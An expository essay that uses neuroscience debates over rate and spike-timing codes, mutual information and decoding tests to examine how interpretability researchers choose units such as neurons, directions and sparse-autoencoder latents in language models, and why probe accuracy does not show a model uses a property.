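# What the neural coding debates in neuroscience teach about choosing units of interpretability

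## What are a neural code and a unit of interpretability?

A neural code is the set of properties of neural activity that carry information from one part of a nervous system to another. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over which properties belong in it: the number of electrical pulses a cell sends, their timing, or the pattern across many cells. A unit of interpretability is one of the parts into which an analyst divides an artificial neural network's activity to explain it. Researchers who study language models have tried using single artificial neurons, directions across many neurons, and the entries of learned dictionaries as units. Recordings of brain cells and network layers both contain far more detail than an explanation can use, so analysts in both fields have to decide which details the system itself depends on.

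### Spikes, firing rates and tuning curves

Neurons signal over long distances with spikes, also called action potentials, which are electrical pulses that pass any point on a nerve fibre within a few thousandths of a second. The spikes in one fibre are nearly identical in size and shape, so a spike train, the sequence of spikes from one cell, can vary only in how many spikes it contains and when they occur.

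The simplest summary of a spike train is the firing rate, the number of spikes in a time window divided by the window's length. For example, 8 spikes in 100 milliseconds make a rate of 80 per second. An online textbook from the Swiss university EPFL gives 100 and 500 milliseconds as typical windows. A spike count code, or rate code, is a candidate code in which only the number of spikes in the window matters. In a spike timing code, it also matters when the spikes occur within the window. Which code a brain area uses depends on the readout, the later part of the system that takes in the signal and acts on it.

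Experimenters usually describe a sensory neuron by its tuning curve, a plot of its average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. A cell in the visual cortex may fire most for a vertical bar and less as the bar tilts away, which gives a bell-shaped curve. The average leaves out trial-to-trial variability. When the experimenter shows the same bar again, the cell fires a different number of spikes, which limits how much a single response can reveal about the stimulus. A common measure of this variability is the Fano factor, the variance of the spike count divided by its mean. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, analysed visual cortex cells with a Fano factor of one. In such cells, the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. A mean of 4 spikes therefore has a standard deviation of 2, half the mean, while a mean of 100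 has a standard deviation of 10, a tenth of the mean.

Variability also affects how to read the tuning curve. Butts and Goldman calculated how much a model cell's responses to each stimulus reduce uncertainty about what the stimulus was. With little noise, the cell gave the most information about stimuli 37 degrees to either side of its peak, close to the steepest part of the curve, where a small change in angle changes the rate most. With four times the noise, it gave the most information about the stimulus at the peak. The usual practice of labelling a cell by the stimulus it responds to most strongly therefore suits noisy cells better than reliable ones, and the tuning curve alone is not enough to tell which kind a cell is.

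### From Adrian's counts to the revival of timing

The rate idea goes back to a 1926 paper by the Cambridge physiologist Edgar Adrian and his colleague Yngve Zotterman, which *Mechanotransduction in the muscle spindle* (Bewick and Banks, 2014) calls one of the landmark papers of neuroscience. They cut down a small frog muscle until it held a single stretch-sensitive organ, then stretched the muscle and amplified the pulses in its one nerve fibre. Adrian (1932) reported in his Nobel lecture, *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres*, that in such recordings the pulses stayed the same size as the stretch increased, but their frequency rose from about 10 a second to 50 or more. He concluded that a fibre could vary its message only through the frequency and total number of pulses, and added that the body compensates by using many fibres at once. Firing rates became the standard measure for sensory and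 cortical neurons, partly because they are easy to obtain. The theorists Donald MacKay and Warren McCulloch defended timing in 1952, arguing that a code based on spike times could use a nerve connection's capacity more efficiently. But cortical cells in living animals fire very irregularly, and many researchers took this irregularity to be noise that the brain must average away.

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested whether the cell's own spike generator was the source of that noise. In living slices of rat cortex, they blocked the synapses with drugs and repeatedly injected the same current into a cell. Under a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the timing of the first spike varied by about 0.6 milliseconds across trials, but that of the last spike varied by about 31 milliseconds. When they added rapid fluctuations like those that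 synapses produce, all ten cells they analysed could time nearly all of their spikes to within a millisecond. The spike count varied by only about 10% under constant current and 5% under fluctuating current, so an experimenter who only counted spikes would have missed the difference in timing. The result showed that cortical cells can time spikes precisely, though Mainen and Sejnowski noted that it did not show that the brain uses this precision. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) soon added evidence that the spiking mechanism is not noisy in the living brain either, which pointed to another source for the irregular firing.

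Reaction times provided another argument against averaging spikes over long windows. The EPFL textbook chapter *The Problem of Neural Coding* points out that a fly can change its flight direction 30 to 40 milliseconds after a new stimulus. In that time, a downstream cell has received only one or two spikes. This is good evidence against counting spikes over half a second, but not against counting over 10 milliseconds or adding up the spikes of many similar cells at once. A count in a short enough window is nearly a list of spike times anyway, and even the delay before the first spike, which seems purely about timing, tends to be short when the firing rate is high.

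Neuroscientists have since replaced the simple opposition between rate and timing with measurements. In *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026) distinguish two of these. The encoding window is the shortest stretch of the response that contains all the information a neuron carries about the stimulus, and the encoding timescale is the coarsest time resolution that preserves all of that information. If the window is longer than the timescale, the position of spikes inside the window matters and the encoding is temporal. In the part of rat cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers, the window is 30 to 40 milliseconds and the timescale is 5 milliseconds. A cell there usually fires at most once in that window, so the timing of a single spike identifies which whisker moved. In primary sensory cortex, the timescale is 2 to 5 milliseconds for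 touch, 5 to 10 for hearing and 10 to 100 for vision.

### Activation vectors, features and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside the model, each token position has an activation vector, a list of numbers that the network computes and recomputes as the text passes through its layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer makes two additions to this vector:

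h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer. Attn(h) is the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and MLP(h′) is the output of a block that transforms each position separately. Because each component only adds its output to the vector, the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of all earlier outputs. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

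The equations leave out the normalization layers. Before a component receives the vector, a typical model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries (some models skip this step), divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Doubling the whole vector therefore barely changes what the next component receives, but it means that a later addition of fixed size changes the vector's direction less.

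A feature is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, such as the text being in French or the current word naming a colour. Early interpretability work looked for features in individual neurons. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this approach to the neuron doctrine of neuroscience, the view that the single cell is the basic unit of the nervous system. The approach ran into trouble because many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also give an architectural reason to doubt it. Inside an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the individual axes matter to the computation. Nothing in the residual stream singles out its axes in this way, so a feature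 there could lie along any direction.

Many researchers therefore work with directions. A direction is such a line, given by a vector of length one. Projecting an activation vector onto this line measures how far the activation extends along it. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some features (the weak version) or all features (the strong version) as directions.

Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. If three feature directions sit 120 degrees apart and one feature is active with strength 1, the projections onto the other two are −0.5, although neither feature is present. This interference is tolerable if few features are active at once, because a threshold then removes most of the false readings. It can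 also be small in a space of thousands of dimensions, where an enormous number of directions can be almost perpendicular. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since each neuron's axis would overlap with many feature directions. But polysemantic neurons do not establish that there is superposition. Barez and colleagues, who treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons.

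Researchers usually look for a feature they can already name by training a probe. They collect activations from inputs with and without the property, such as sentences in the past and present tense, and fit a simple classifier, often logistic regression, to predict the property from those activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

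### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active elements of a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz

E is the encoder matrix and b a list of offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so z is a list of coefficients that are either zero or positive, one for each latent. A latent is an element of the dictionary; Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers prefer the word to "feature", which has come to mean several different things. D is the decoder matrix. Its columns are the latents' directions, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of those columns, each multiplied by its coefficient. The dictionary usually has several times as many latents as h has entries. Training minimizes the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

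L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and λ is a positive number the researcher chooses to weight sparsity against accuracy. Penalizing the number of active latents would express the aim more directly, but small changes to the active coefficients don't change that number, so it provides no gradient for training. The columns of D normally have length one. Without this constraint, the SAE could halve the penalty by halving every coefficient and doubling every column, with the same latents active.

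The penalty also makes coefficients too small even when a feature is plainly present, a side effect called shrinkage. Later designs avoid it. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients for each vector. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and passes any value above it unchanged.

### Two signals, read several ways

Suppose that a neuron fires four times in the 100 milliseconds after a stimulus appears. The table shows three trains it might produce.

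| Reading | Train A | Train B | Train C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike times (ms) | 12, 20, 55, 63 | 22, 30, 65, 73 | 12, 47, 55, 63 |
| Spike count | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Intervals (ms) | 8, 35, 8 | 8, 35, 8 | 35, 8, 8 |

All three trains have the same spike count, a rate of 40 per second, which leaves out when the spikes came. The intervals between spikes distinguish C from A, but not A from B, because B is the same train 10 milliseconds later and the intervals don't include the delay after the stimulus. Only the spike times distinguish all three. Measuring them requires a clock that starts with the stimulus, which the experimenter has but a cell deep in the brain may lack. The times must also be measured finely enough, since splitting the window into two bins of 50 milliseconds puts two spikes in each bin for every train.

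For example, a layer with three neurons might have the activation vector h = (3, 4, 12), and an SAE for this layer might have four latents, with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, −0.8, 0.6). There are more latents than dimensions, so the directions can't all be orthogonal. The vector is exactly 5 times the first direction plus 12 times the second. With λ = 1, coefficients of 5 and 12 give a loss of 17, all from the penalty. Coefficients of 4.5 and 11.5 give a squared error of 0.5 and a penalty of 16, for a loss of 16.5, so an encoder that minimized the loss for this vector would output the smaller pair, which is an example of shrinkage.

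| Reading of (3, 4, 12) | Result | A different vector with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the second neuron | 4 | (0, 4, 0) |
| Projection on (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | (3, 4, 0) |
| Norm | 13 | (12, 4, 3) |
| Sparse coefficients | 4.5, 11.5, 0, 0 | (2.6, 4.3, 12) |

The three neuron values together lose nothing, but an analyst who studies neurons one at a time misses the pattern across them. The projection loses everything perpendicular to the chosen direction. The norm, which is the vector's length (here √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13), keeps the size and loses the direction. The sparse coefficients keep much of both the size and the direction, but lose the remainder that the dictionary does not reconstruct, here (0.3, 0.4, 0.5). The readings can also differ on what is present. The third latent points along the first neuron's axis, so the vector's projection onto it is 3, but its coefficient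 is zero. In the SAE's decomposition, that 3 is interference from the first latent.

If the input changed, every number in both tables might change with it, and an analyst could then find a correlation between the input and any of them. That correlation would reflect the signal and the analyst's method of measuring it, but would not show that the rest of the system uses the number. The EPFL chapter gives an example from the brain. Experimenters often average a neuron's response over many repetitions of a stimulus to get a smooth, informative curve, but a frog that wants to catch a fly cannot wait for the fly to repeat its path. If the frog uses such an average, it must be because many similar cells respond at once and a later cell adds up their responses. In a language model, the next component receives the vector after normalization and multiplies it by fixed weights. Whether 4, 5, 13 or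 the pair 4.5 and 11.5 comes closest to what that component responds to depends on those weights and cannot be determined from the activation vector alone.

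## Does carrying information make a property part of the code?

When researchers say that a property of neural activity codes for a stimulus, they may mean that the property varies with the stimulus, that later stages of the system can read it, or that later stages do read it. These claims need different evidence, and a weaker one can be true when a stronger one is false. For example, when an animal looks at a bar, the oxygen level in the blood of its visual cortex varies with the bar's angle, much as firing rates do, so an experimenter could estimate the angle from the oxygen level. Brette (2015) points out in *Philosophy of the Spike* that the oxygen level therefore "encodes" the angle by the usual standard, although the brain clearly does not compute with it.

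### What mutual information measures

Neuroscientists often test whether a property varies with the stimulus by estimating mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication:

I(S;R) = Σ p(s,r) log₂ [p(s,r) / (p(s)p(r))]

S is the stimulus, R is the measured response, and the sum runs over every pair of values they can take. The probability of a pair is p(s,r), and p(s)p(r) is what that probability would be if stimulus and response were unrelated. If they are unrelated, every logarithm is zero, and so is the information. If there are two equally likely stimuli and the stimulus can always be identified from the response, the information is 1 bit. If the response indicates the right stimulus only 80% of the time, with errors equally common for both stimuli, the information is about 0.28 bits.

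*MINT* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software toolbox for such analyses, describes mutual information as how well an ideal observer can predict one variable from single observations of the other. This observer knows all the probabilities in the formula and can apply any rule to them, so mutual information sets an upper limit on what any real decoder could achieve. But the formula doesn't include what happens to the response afterwards. A cell that always fires 2 spikes for a vertical bar and 6 for a horizontal one carries 1 bit about which bar appeared, and so does a cell that always fires 6 for one and 7 for the other. A later cell that responds whenever it receives more than 4 spikes can distinguish the bars only if its input comes from the first cell.

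Processing also cannot add information about the stimulus. If visual cortex gets information about a picture only through the eyes, then the light receptors carry at least as much information about whether the picture contains a face as any cortical area does. The cortex can put this information into a form that other cells can use, but mutual information does not measure that. Lorenz and colleagues note that early studies of this kind considered only how neural activity encodes information, regardless of how later stages might use it.

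### Brette's case against the observer's view

Brette argues that the long dispute over rate and timing took the position of an outside observer, who sees both the stimulus and the spikes and asks how one varies with the other. The argument has four premises:

1. Firing rates and spike times both vary with the stimulus, whichever theory is right.

2. Neurons receive spikes. A rate is an average that someone computes from spikes.

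3. A rate theory therefore has to claim that these averages are enough to predict what the system does next, so that a model of spikes reduces to a model of rates.

4. Such a reduction works only under strict conditions, and there is little evidence that the brain meets them.

Brette concludes that the rate theory is a convenient assumption about method, and that its supporters have the burden of proving it.

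The first premise holds even if spike times carry the whole message. A cell that saves energy by firing only when there is something to process will fire more for some stimuli than for others. Its rate then follows the amount of processing, and an observer will find a good tuning curve.

Average firing rates might not be enough to predict how a later cell responds. Suppose two cells each fire once in every 20 milliseconds, at a random moment but always together. A later cell that needs two spikes within a millisecond will respond every time. If an experimenter combined one cell's spikes from Monday with the other's from Tuesday, both rates would be the same as before, but the later cell would rarely respond. For a reduction from spikes to rates to work, a rule that goes straight from the incoming rates to the outgoing rate has to give the same result as working out the cell's outgoing spikes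 and then taking their rate. Physicists have shown something similar for gases, where pressure and temperature can stand in for the motions of the particles. Brette argues that nobody has established laws of this kind for firing rates.

The fourth premise depends on a calculation about correlations. Cortical cells fire irregularly, and a leading explanation is that their average input stays below the firing threshold, so they fire only when the input fluctuates upwards. Their firing then depends on the variance of the summed input. With N inputs of variance 1 and an average correlation c between pairs, this variance is about N + cN². A cortical cell may have 10,000 inputs, and an average correlation of just 0.0001 would then double the variance from 10,000 to 20,000. Spiking itself creates correlations of about this size, because a cell that fires once for every N spikes it receives has a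 correlation of about 1/N with each of its inputs. Networks pass these correlations on, so firing rates alone don't determine the activity that follows.

The first three premises seem hard to dispute. The fourth is more open, because no reduction is exact, and a rate model could get individual cells slightly wrong and still predict what the animal does. Brette also grants that rate equations match simulations of sparse, randomly connected networks with a lot of independent noise in each cell, but objects that real circuits aren't like this. Experiments can address both the anatomy and the size of a rate model's errors without first settling who has the burden of proof.

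### Why an average cannot be a symbol

Osborne, Palmer and colleagues had made a related objection to rates in *Combinatorial coding in neural populations* (2008). A symbol in a code, like a letter in a text, has to be observable each time it occurs. Experimenters define a cell's firing rate at a given moment as its probability of firing, which they estimate by repeating the stimulus many times. The brain gets only one trial and cannot observe this probability, so a rate in this sense cannot be a symbol.

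A spike count is observable on a single trial, and it can stand in for the rate if the cell fires many spikes before its rate changes. Many researchers thought that the count was also the best possible guide to the rate, because cortical cells behave roughly like Poisson neurons, idealized cells whose chance of firing at each moment depends only on the current rate. Osborne and colleagues showed that this is true only if the rate is constant. For a Poisson neuron with rate r(t), the probability density of spikes at times t₁ to tₙ is

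P(t₁, …, tₙ | r) = (1/n!) exp(−∫r(t)dt) r(t₁)r(t₂)…r(tₙ)

If r is constant, the product at the end is rⁿ, so the spike times affect it only if r changes. For example, a cell's rate over 100 milliseconds might follow one of two equally likely courses, either 60 spikes per second in the first half and 20 in the second (an average of 40), or 20 and then 100 (an average of 60). If the cell fires once, in the first half, the odds are 22 to 1 in favour of the slower course, and the expected average rate is about 41 spikes per second. If the single spike comes in the second half instead, the count is the same, but the odds are only 1.5 to 1 and the expected average rate is about 48.

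Osborne and colleagues found the same effect in recordings of 36 cells from MT, an area of monkey visual cortex that responds to motion. The best estimate of the rate differed by 25% depending on the timing of spikes within a short window. The pooled spike counts of all 36 cells over 24 milliseconds carried much less than 2 bits of information about the underlying rate, too little to distinguish four levels reliably. Yet the monkey's eye movements, which depend on MT, reflect about 12 bits of information about a moving target. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that the brain probably pools more than 36 cells, but they took the gap as a reason to look at other codes.

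Osborne and colleagues then built artificial populations out of cells recorded one at a time, and compared the total spike count with the pattern of which cells fired and which stayed silent. The patterns carried more than twice as much information about the motion. They wrote that they did not know whether the cortex uses the extra information, so the result establishes only that the patterns vary with the stimulus. Their argument about symbols rules out the average over repetitions, but leaves open a spike count code that uses a short window or adds up many cells.

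### The dispute over coding as a metaphor

Brette later extended the criticism from rates to neural coding in general. As Barack and Jaegle (2019) summarize that argument, coding involves a correspondence between stimulus and activity, a representation of the stimulus, and a causal role for the activity. Brette accepts the correspondence and rejects the other two.

Brette (2019) gives the reasons in *Neural coding*, a response to more than two dozen commentaries. One is that a code needs a reader who already knows how spikes correspond to stimuli. Many sensory cells adapt, firing less and less while a stimulus stays constant, and researchers have described this as a way to transmit more information. But the extra information is available only to someone who knows how the correspondence has shifted. The experimenter knows this, whereas the cells that receive the spikes have no independent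 access to the stimulus. Another reason is that coding explanations run in one direction, from stimulus to spikes to behaviour, while the brain and its surroundings constantly affect each other.

Some commentators thought more evidence would solve the problem. By Brette's account, Gulli saw a familiar warning against confusing correlation with causation and offered a checklist of further tests, and Jones and Kording called for experiments that intervene. Brette replied with the example of an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. People who arrive early usually find a space, and so will anyone who decides to come earlier, so both correlation and intervention indicate that arrival time is the cause. Yet if everybody came earlier, two people would still have nowhere to park. The example shows that intervening on one part may reveal little about how the whole works, even if it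 correctly identifies the cause for an individual employee.

Barack and Jaegle defended explaining a system by taking it apart, which they consider coherent and essential for building models of the brain. They also argued that one-way relations between pairs of elements are compatible with loops in the system as a whole. Brette replied with the example of three gears that all touch one another. Any two of them would turn, but the three together are stuck for a reason that can't be found by studying pairs.

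Other replies tried to say which correspondences should count. Schultz and Gava defined the neural code as the set of rules that neurons obey. They denied that heart cells encode running speed in their firing rate, arguing that no reasonable coding analysis would choose those variables. Brette objected that the dispute is about what makes an analysis reasonable. De Wit and colleagues proposed judging a correspondence by whether the brain can decode the activity, rather than whether the experimenter can. Brette thought even this went too far, because decoding means recovering the original message and the brain does not turn its spikes back into angles or speeds.

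De Wit and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument if "decode" only means "respond differently to". A later cell's response can depend on the timing of its inputs without the cell reconstructing anything, and experimenters can test whether it does. That dependence is enough for a neural code in the sense of the properties by which one part of a nervous system informs another. Researchers often find that they can decode a stimulus and then write as if the brain did so too, and Brette's objection does count against that.

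Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* that coding is an insufficient guide for building an AI that learns to achieve goals in a complex, changing environment. Brette quotes them as saying that the richest insights had come from the study of control, optimization and learning. Their advice is about how to build a system, and it leaves open how to analyse one that already exists.

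### Timescales of encoding and readout

Panzeri and colleagues define measurable quantities that distinguish encoding from use. Their encoding timescale is the coarsest time resolution that preserves all of a cell's information about the stimulus. It depends only on how the spikes vary, and it cannot be finer than the best precision with which a cell can time its spikes. Mainen and Sejnowski found millisecond precision in slices of rat cortex.

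To find out whether later stages can read such fine timing, experimenters measure the discrimination timescale, the smallest difference in timing that an animal can learn to report. They do this by creating the activity themselves. In one series of studies, rats learned to distinguish simultaneous electrical pulses at two nearby points in the cortex from pulses delivered at slightly different times. They could detect gaps of 1 millisecond in the touch area, 3 in the hearing area and 15 in the visual area. These gaps roughly match the encoding timescales of the same areas, so later stages can in principle use most or all of the available precision. But these experiments show what a trained rat's brain can do with artificial pulses. The same brain may ignore fine timing in a task that doesn't require it, such as telling apart coarse textures, which produce differences that are clear even over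 tens of milliseconds.

The intersection timescale, meant to capture what the animal uses, is the coarsest resolution that preserves all the stimulus information that also shows up in the animal's choices. Panzeri and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary cell that fires about 10 milliseconds after one picture appears, usually twice, and about 90 milliseconds after another, usually three times. Spike times measured to within 50 milliseconds identify the picture perfectly. But if the animal decides by counting spikes over the whole 100 milliseconds, it will make a mistake whenever the count is unusual. The encoding timescale is about 50 milliseconds, and the intersection timescale is 100.

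Panzeri and colleagues also define a consistency timescale, which measures how long the encoded information stays the same. It can reach several seconds in areas involved in decisions, even where the information at each moment depends on precise timing.

### Intersection information

Intersection information is the part of the stimulus information in a signal that is also present in the animal's choice. If an animal relies on a signal, it should answer correctly more often on trials where the signal is right. Suppose an animal reports which of two stimuli it saw on each of 100 trials, and answers correctly on 80. An experimenter records two signals, each of which identifies the stimulus correctly on 80 trials, but the animal uses only one of them.

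| Trials | Used signal: animal right | Unused signal: animal right |
|---|---|---|
| Signal decoded correctly (80) | 72 | 64 |
| Signal decoded wrongly (20) | 8 | 16 |

The two signals carry equal information about the stimulus, so distinguishing them requires looking at the animal's choices as well as the stimulus and signals. The animal is right 90% of the time when the signal it uses is right, and 40% of the time when that signal is wrong. It is right 80% of the time whether the unused signal is right or wrong.

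One measure that Panzeri and colleagues describe is the fraction of trials on which the decoded stimulus and the choice are both correct. Here it is 72% in the first case and 64% in the second. The animal ignores the signal in the second case, but two unrelated processes that are each right 80% of the time will still both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of trials. Only the excess over that baseline is evidence of a link between the signal and the choice. Another version of the measure uses information theory to calculate how much of the signal's information about the stimulus appears in the choice.

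Brains probably leave some information unused. Panzeri and colleagues cite work in which a decoder applied to recorded neurons distinguished stimuli more accurately than the animal did, and other work in which the activity patterns that best predicted the stimulus differed from those that best predicted the animal's choice.

Lorenz and colleagues define intersection information as information "used to inform" behaviour, but they calculate it only from how often stimuli, responses and choices occur together. These can occur together for other reasons. Suppose the animal is alert on 60 trials and drowsy on 40. When it is alert, its choices and a signal it doesn't use are always right, and when it is drowsy, both are at chance. Each is then right on 80 trials, and both are right together on about 70, close to the 72 for the used signal. A recording from the muscles that carry out the choice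 would do better still, matching all 80 correct choices, because it reflects a decision the animal has already made. Experimenters can reduce these problems by measuring alertness and looking at signals early in the trial. Panzeri and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence in this field is observational, and that a firmer test would be to change spike timing and look for an effect on behaviour.

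### Probes have the same gap

A researcher who trains a probe on a language model is in the position of Brette's outside observer. High accuracy shows that the activations vary with the probed property, such as tense. A linear probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activations. The model's own components also begin by taking weighted sums, so if a linear probe succeeds, a component with suitable weights could also read the tense, but the probe's success does not show that any component has those weights.

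Suppose, for example, that a layer's activation vector has three entries, and that the first is 1 for past-tense sentences and −1 for present-tense ones. A probe can use this entry to identify the tense of every sentence correctly. Suppose also that the rest of the network depends on the vector only through 2b − c, where b and c are the second and third entries. Leaving normalization aside, the first entry then has no effect on the model's output. The probe would be 100% accurate whether or not the later layers used that entry, because training the probe doesn't involve their weights.

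A transformer could easily carry unused information of this kind. The residual stream is a running sum that starts with the token's own vector, so properties that depend only on the word, such as whether it is a past-tense form, can remain decodable for many layers unless some component cancels them. Such a property may be present in a middle layer only because nothing has removed it.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. Suppose two entries, x and y, are each either 1 or −1, and the property is whether they match. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two can classify all four combinations correctly, so a linear probe will do badly. But if two artificial neurons compute ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(−x − y), their outputs sum to 2 when the entries match and 0 when they don't, so the next layer could easily read the property.

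A researcher can run the 100-trial comparison on a model by checking whether the model and the probe are wrong on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Difficult inputs then cause the same problem as drowsiness, since an ambiguous sentence may mislead both the probe and the model even if the model ignores the direction that the probe found. Changing the activation and watching the output is a more direct test, but the residual stream complicates it. A value that the next layer ignores stays in the stream, where a component ten layers later can read it, so a researcher who looks only one layer ahead could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

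## Can recordings alone rule out a candidate code?

Recordings can refute a candidate code, though they cannot show that the brain uses one. If an animal does better at a task than is possible using only a certain property of its neural activity, it must be relying on something more than that property. *Ruling out and ruling in neural codes* (Jacobs, Fridman and colleagues, 2009) applied this argument in an experiment on the mouse retina.

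### The elimination test

Sheila Nirenberg, one of the experimenters, explains the method in *Strategies for Finding Neural Codes*. The experimenter measures how well an animal does a task, records the spikes the animal has to work with, and decodes them several times. Each decoding keeps only what one candidate code treats as meaningful, such as the spike counts. Let S be the stimulus, N what the candidate code keeps, and C the animal's choice. If the choice depends on the stimulus only through N, then

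I(S;C) ≤ I(S;N)

This is the data processing inequality, the rule that processing cannot add information about the stimulus. Similarly, an animal that uses only N can't be right more often than the best possible guess based on N. If it is right more often, it must be using something besides N.

The conclusion follows only if the decoder performs as well as the code allows. The decoder needs all the cells the animal uses, because hundreds of spike counts together can identify a stimulus that a single count leaves uncertain. An animal using 300 cells could outperform a decoder using 50 even if both only counted spikes. The decoder also needs responses from as many looks at the stimulus as the animal takes. Because nobody knows how the brain decodes its spikes, the experimenter has to use an optimal decoder, which calculates the probability of each stimulus given the response and picks the most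 likely one.

The retina is one of the few places where experimenters can meet these conditions. Its output cells, the ganglion cells, are the brain's only source of visual information. Because signals flow from the retina to the brain and not back, experimenters can remove the retina and record from it in a dish. They can also control how many cells take part by changing the size of the image.

Jacobs and colleagues tested eight mice in a pool with two monitors at one end. One monitor showed a striped grating and the other a plain grey field, and the only way out was a hidden platform on the grating's side. Each image flashed eight times, for 300 milliseconds each time, which is shorter than the interval between a mouse's eye movements. They then showed the same images to isolated retinas. The image covered an estimated 300 to 360 ganglion cells, based on anatomy, and the decoders used responses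 from that many cells.

The spike count decoder used only the number of spikes each cell fired in each flash. The spike timing decoder used when each cell fired. It modeled the cells as Poisson neurons whose firing rates over time depended on the stimulus, so it treated each spike as independent of the others. A third decoder, for what Jacobs and colleagues called a temporal correlation code, used a rate that also depended on the time since that cell's last spike.

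The mice stayed above 70% correct until the stripes reached about 0.4 cycles per degree of visual angle. The spike count decoder stayed above 70% only up to about 0.1, so it needed stripes four times as wide. The spike timing decoder came much closer but still did significantly worse than the mice (p < 0.02). The temporal correlation decoder did not differ significantly from them (p > 0.3).

The raw recordings show why counting failed. One cell fired an average of 8 to 10 spikes for the grey field and 0 to 1.5 for the widest stripes. As the stripes became finer, the counts moved closer to those for grey, but the pattern of firing over time stayed visibly different. Adding more cells would not have made the count code work, because its performance had almost stopped improving well before 300 cells. Counting spikes in windows of 50 or 100 milliseconds hardly helped either.

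### How strong the refutation is

The results for counts and for timing refute different things. A spike count discards the spike times, so the data processing inequality applies directly. But the spike timing and temporal correlation decoders used the same spike times and differed only in their assumptions about how one spike affects the chance of the next. The timing decoder's shortfall therefore weakens the hypothesis that the brain treats each spike as independent evidence, but not the hypothesis that spike times are the signal.

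The decoders also treated the cells as independent by multiplying their separate probabilities. A brain that used correlations between the cells' counts might extract more information from them, so the measured performance is not strictly an upper limit for counting. Nirenberg cites several studies in which assuming independence made little difference, and lists codes that involve correlations between cells among those still to test. Such correlations seem unlikely to close a fourfold gap in stripe width, but they could matter for the timing code's much smaller shortfall.

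Another assumption is that a retina in a dish responds as it would in a living animal. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* casts some doubt on this. In awake mice, ganglion cells generally had high baseline firing, whereas many cells in isolated retinas are silent most of the time. A cell that is already firing can signal by slowing down as well as by speeding up, so its spike count might carry more information than the same cell's count in a dish. But higher baseline firing could also add noise, which would reduce that information. Repeating the test with recordings from awake animals would show which effect is larger.

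A code that passes has enough information to explain the behaviour, but so does any code that keeps more detail. The complete record of every spike would pass, even if the brain ignores some of it. The test can therefore rule out candidates but can't show which of the remaining ones the brain uses, and Nirenberg describes the temporal correlation code only as viable.

### When the neurons do better than the animal

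In the cortex, experimenters can rarely record every cell that contributes to a decision, so if a decoder does worse than the animal, the missing cells may be the reason. Often, though, even a single cell can outperform the animal, and then the elimination test can't rule anything out.

In *Neural codes for perceptual discrimination in primary somatosensory cortex*, Luna, Hernandez and colleagues (2005) had two monkeys feel a vibration on a fingertip and, three seconds later, another, then report which had the higher frequency. One vibration was always at 22 cycles per second (Hz), and the other was between 14 and 30 Hz. The researchers recorded 146 cells in the primary touch area of the cortex. Many of these cells fire a short burst of spikes for each cycle of the vibration, so the frequency can be worked out from the regular intervals between spikes, the firing rate, the number of spikes,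 the rate of bursts or the number of bursts.

Decoders based on the intervals were far more precise than the monkeys. For one example cell, such a decoder could detect a difference of 0.22 Hz, while the monkeys needed about 4 to 7 Hz. Thresholds based on firing rates were similar to the monkeys' own. This similarity is fairly weak evidence for rates, although the group had relied on it in earlier work. The monkeys may lose precision after the touch area, for instance while they remember the first vibration. And if one cell's rate had a threshold of 5 Hz, averaging 100 such cells with independent noise would lower the threshold to 0.5 Hz, because averaging N cells reduces the noise by a factor of √N. Whether rate-based thresholds match the monkeys' therefore depends on how many cells the brain combines and how much of their noise they share.

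Luna and colleagues found a better way to separate the candidates by looking for a situation where they lead to different mistakes. They kept one vibration at 500 milliseconds and changed the other to 250 or 750. This change should not affect a monkey that relied on the interval between spikes, but it should badly mislead one that counted every spike, because a 22 Hz vibration has 5.5 cycles in 250 milliseconds, the same number as an 11 Hz vibration has in 500.

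| Source of the estimate | Effect of shortening a vibration on its apparent frequency |
|---|---|
| Intervals between spikes | None |
| Firing rate | Higher |
| Number of spikes | Much lower |
| Rate of bursts | No significant change |
| Number of bursts | Much lower |
| The monkeys' own judgements | 2.3 to 4.3 Hz lower |

None of the five candidate codes matched how the monkeys' judgments shifted when the vibration's length changed. Firing rate predicted a shift in the wrong direction because the cells responded most strongly at the start of a vibration, which raised the average for short ones. The two counts predicted shifts in the right direction, but too large. Lengthening the vibration made the monkeys judge its frequency 0.6 to 2.7 Hz higher, a smaller effect than shortening it had, which suggested that early spikes mattered more than late ones.

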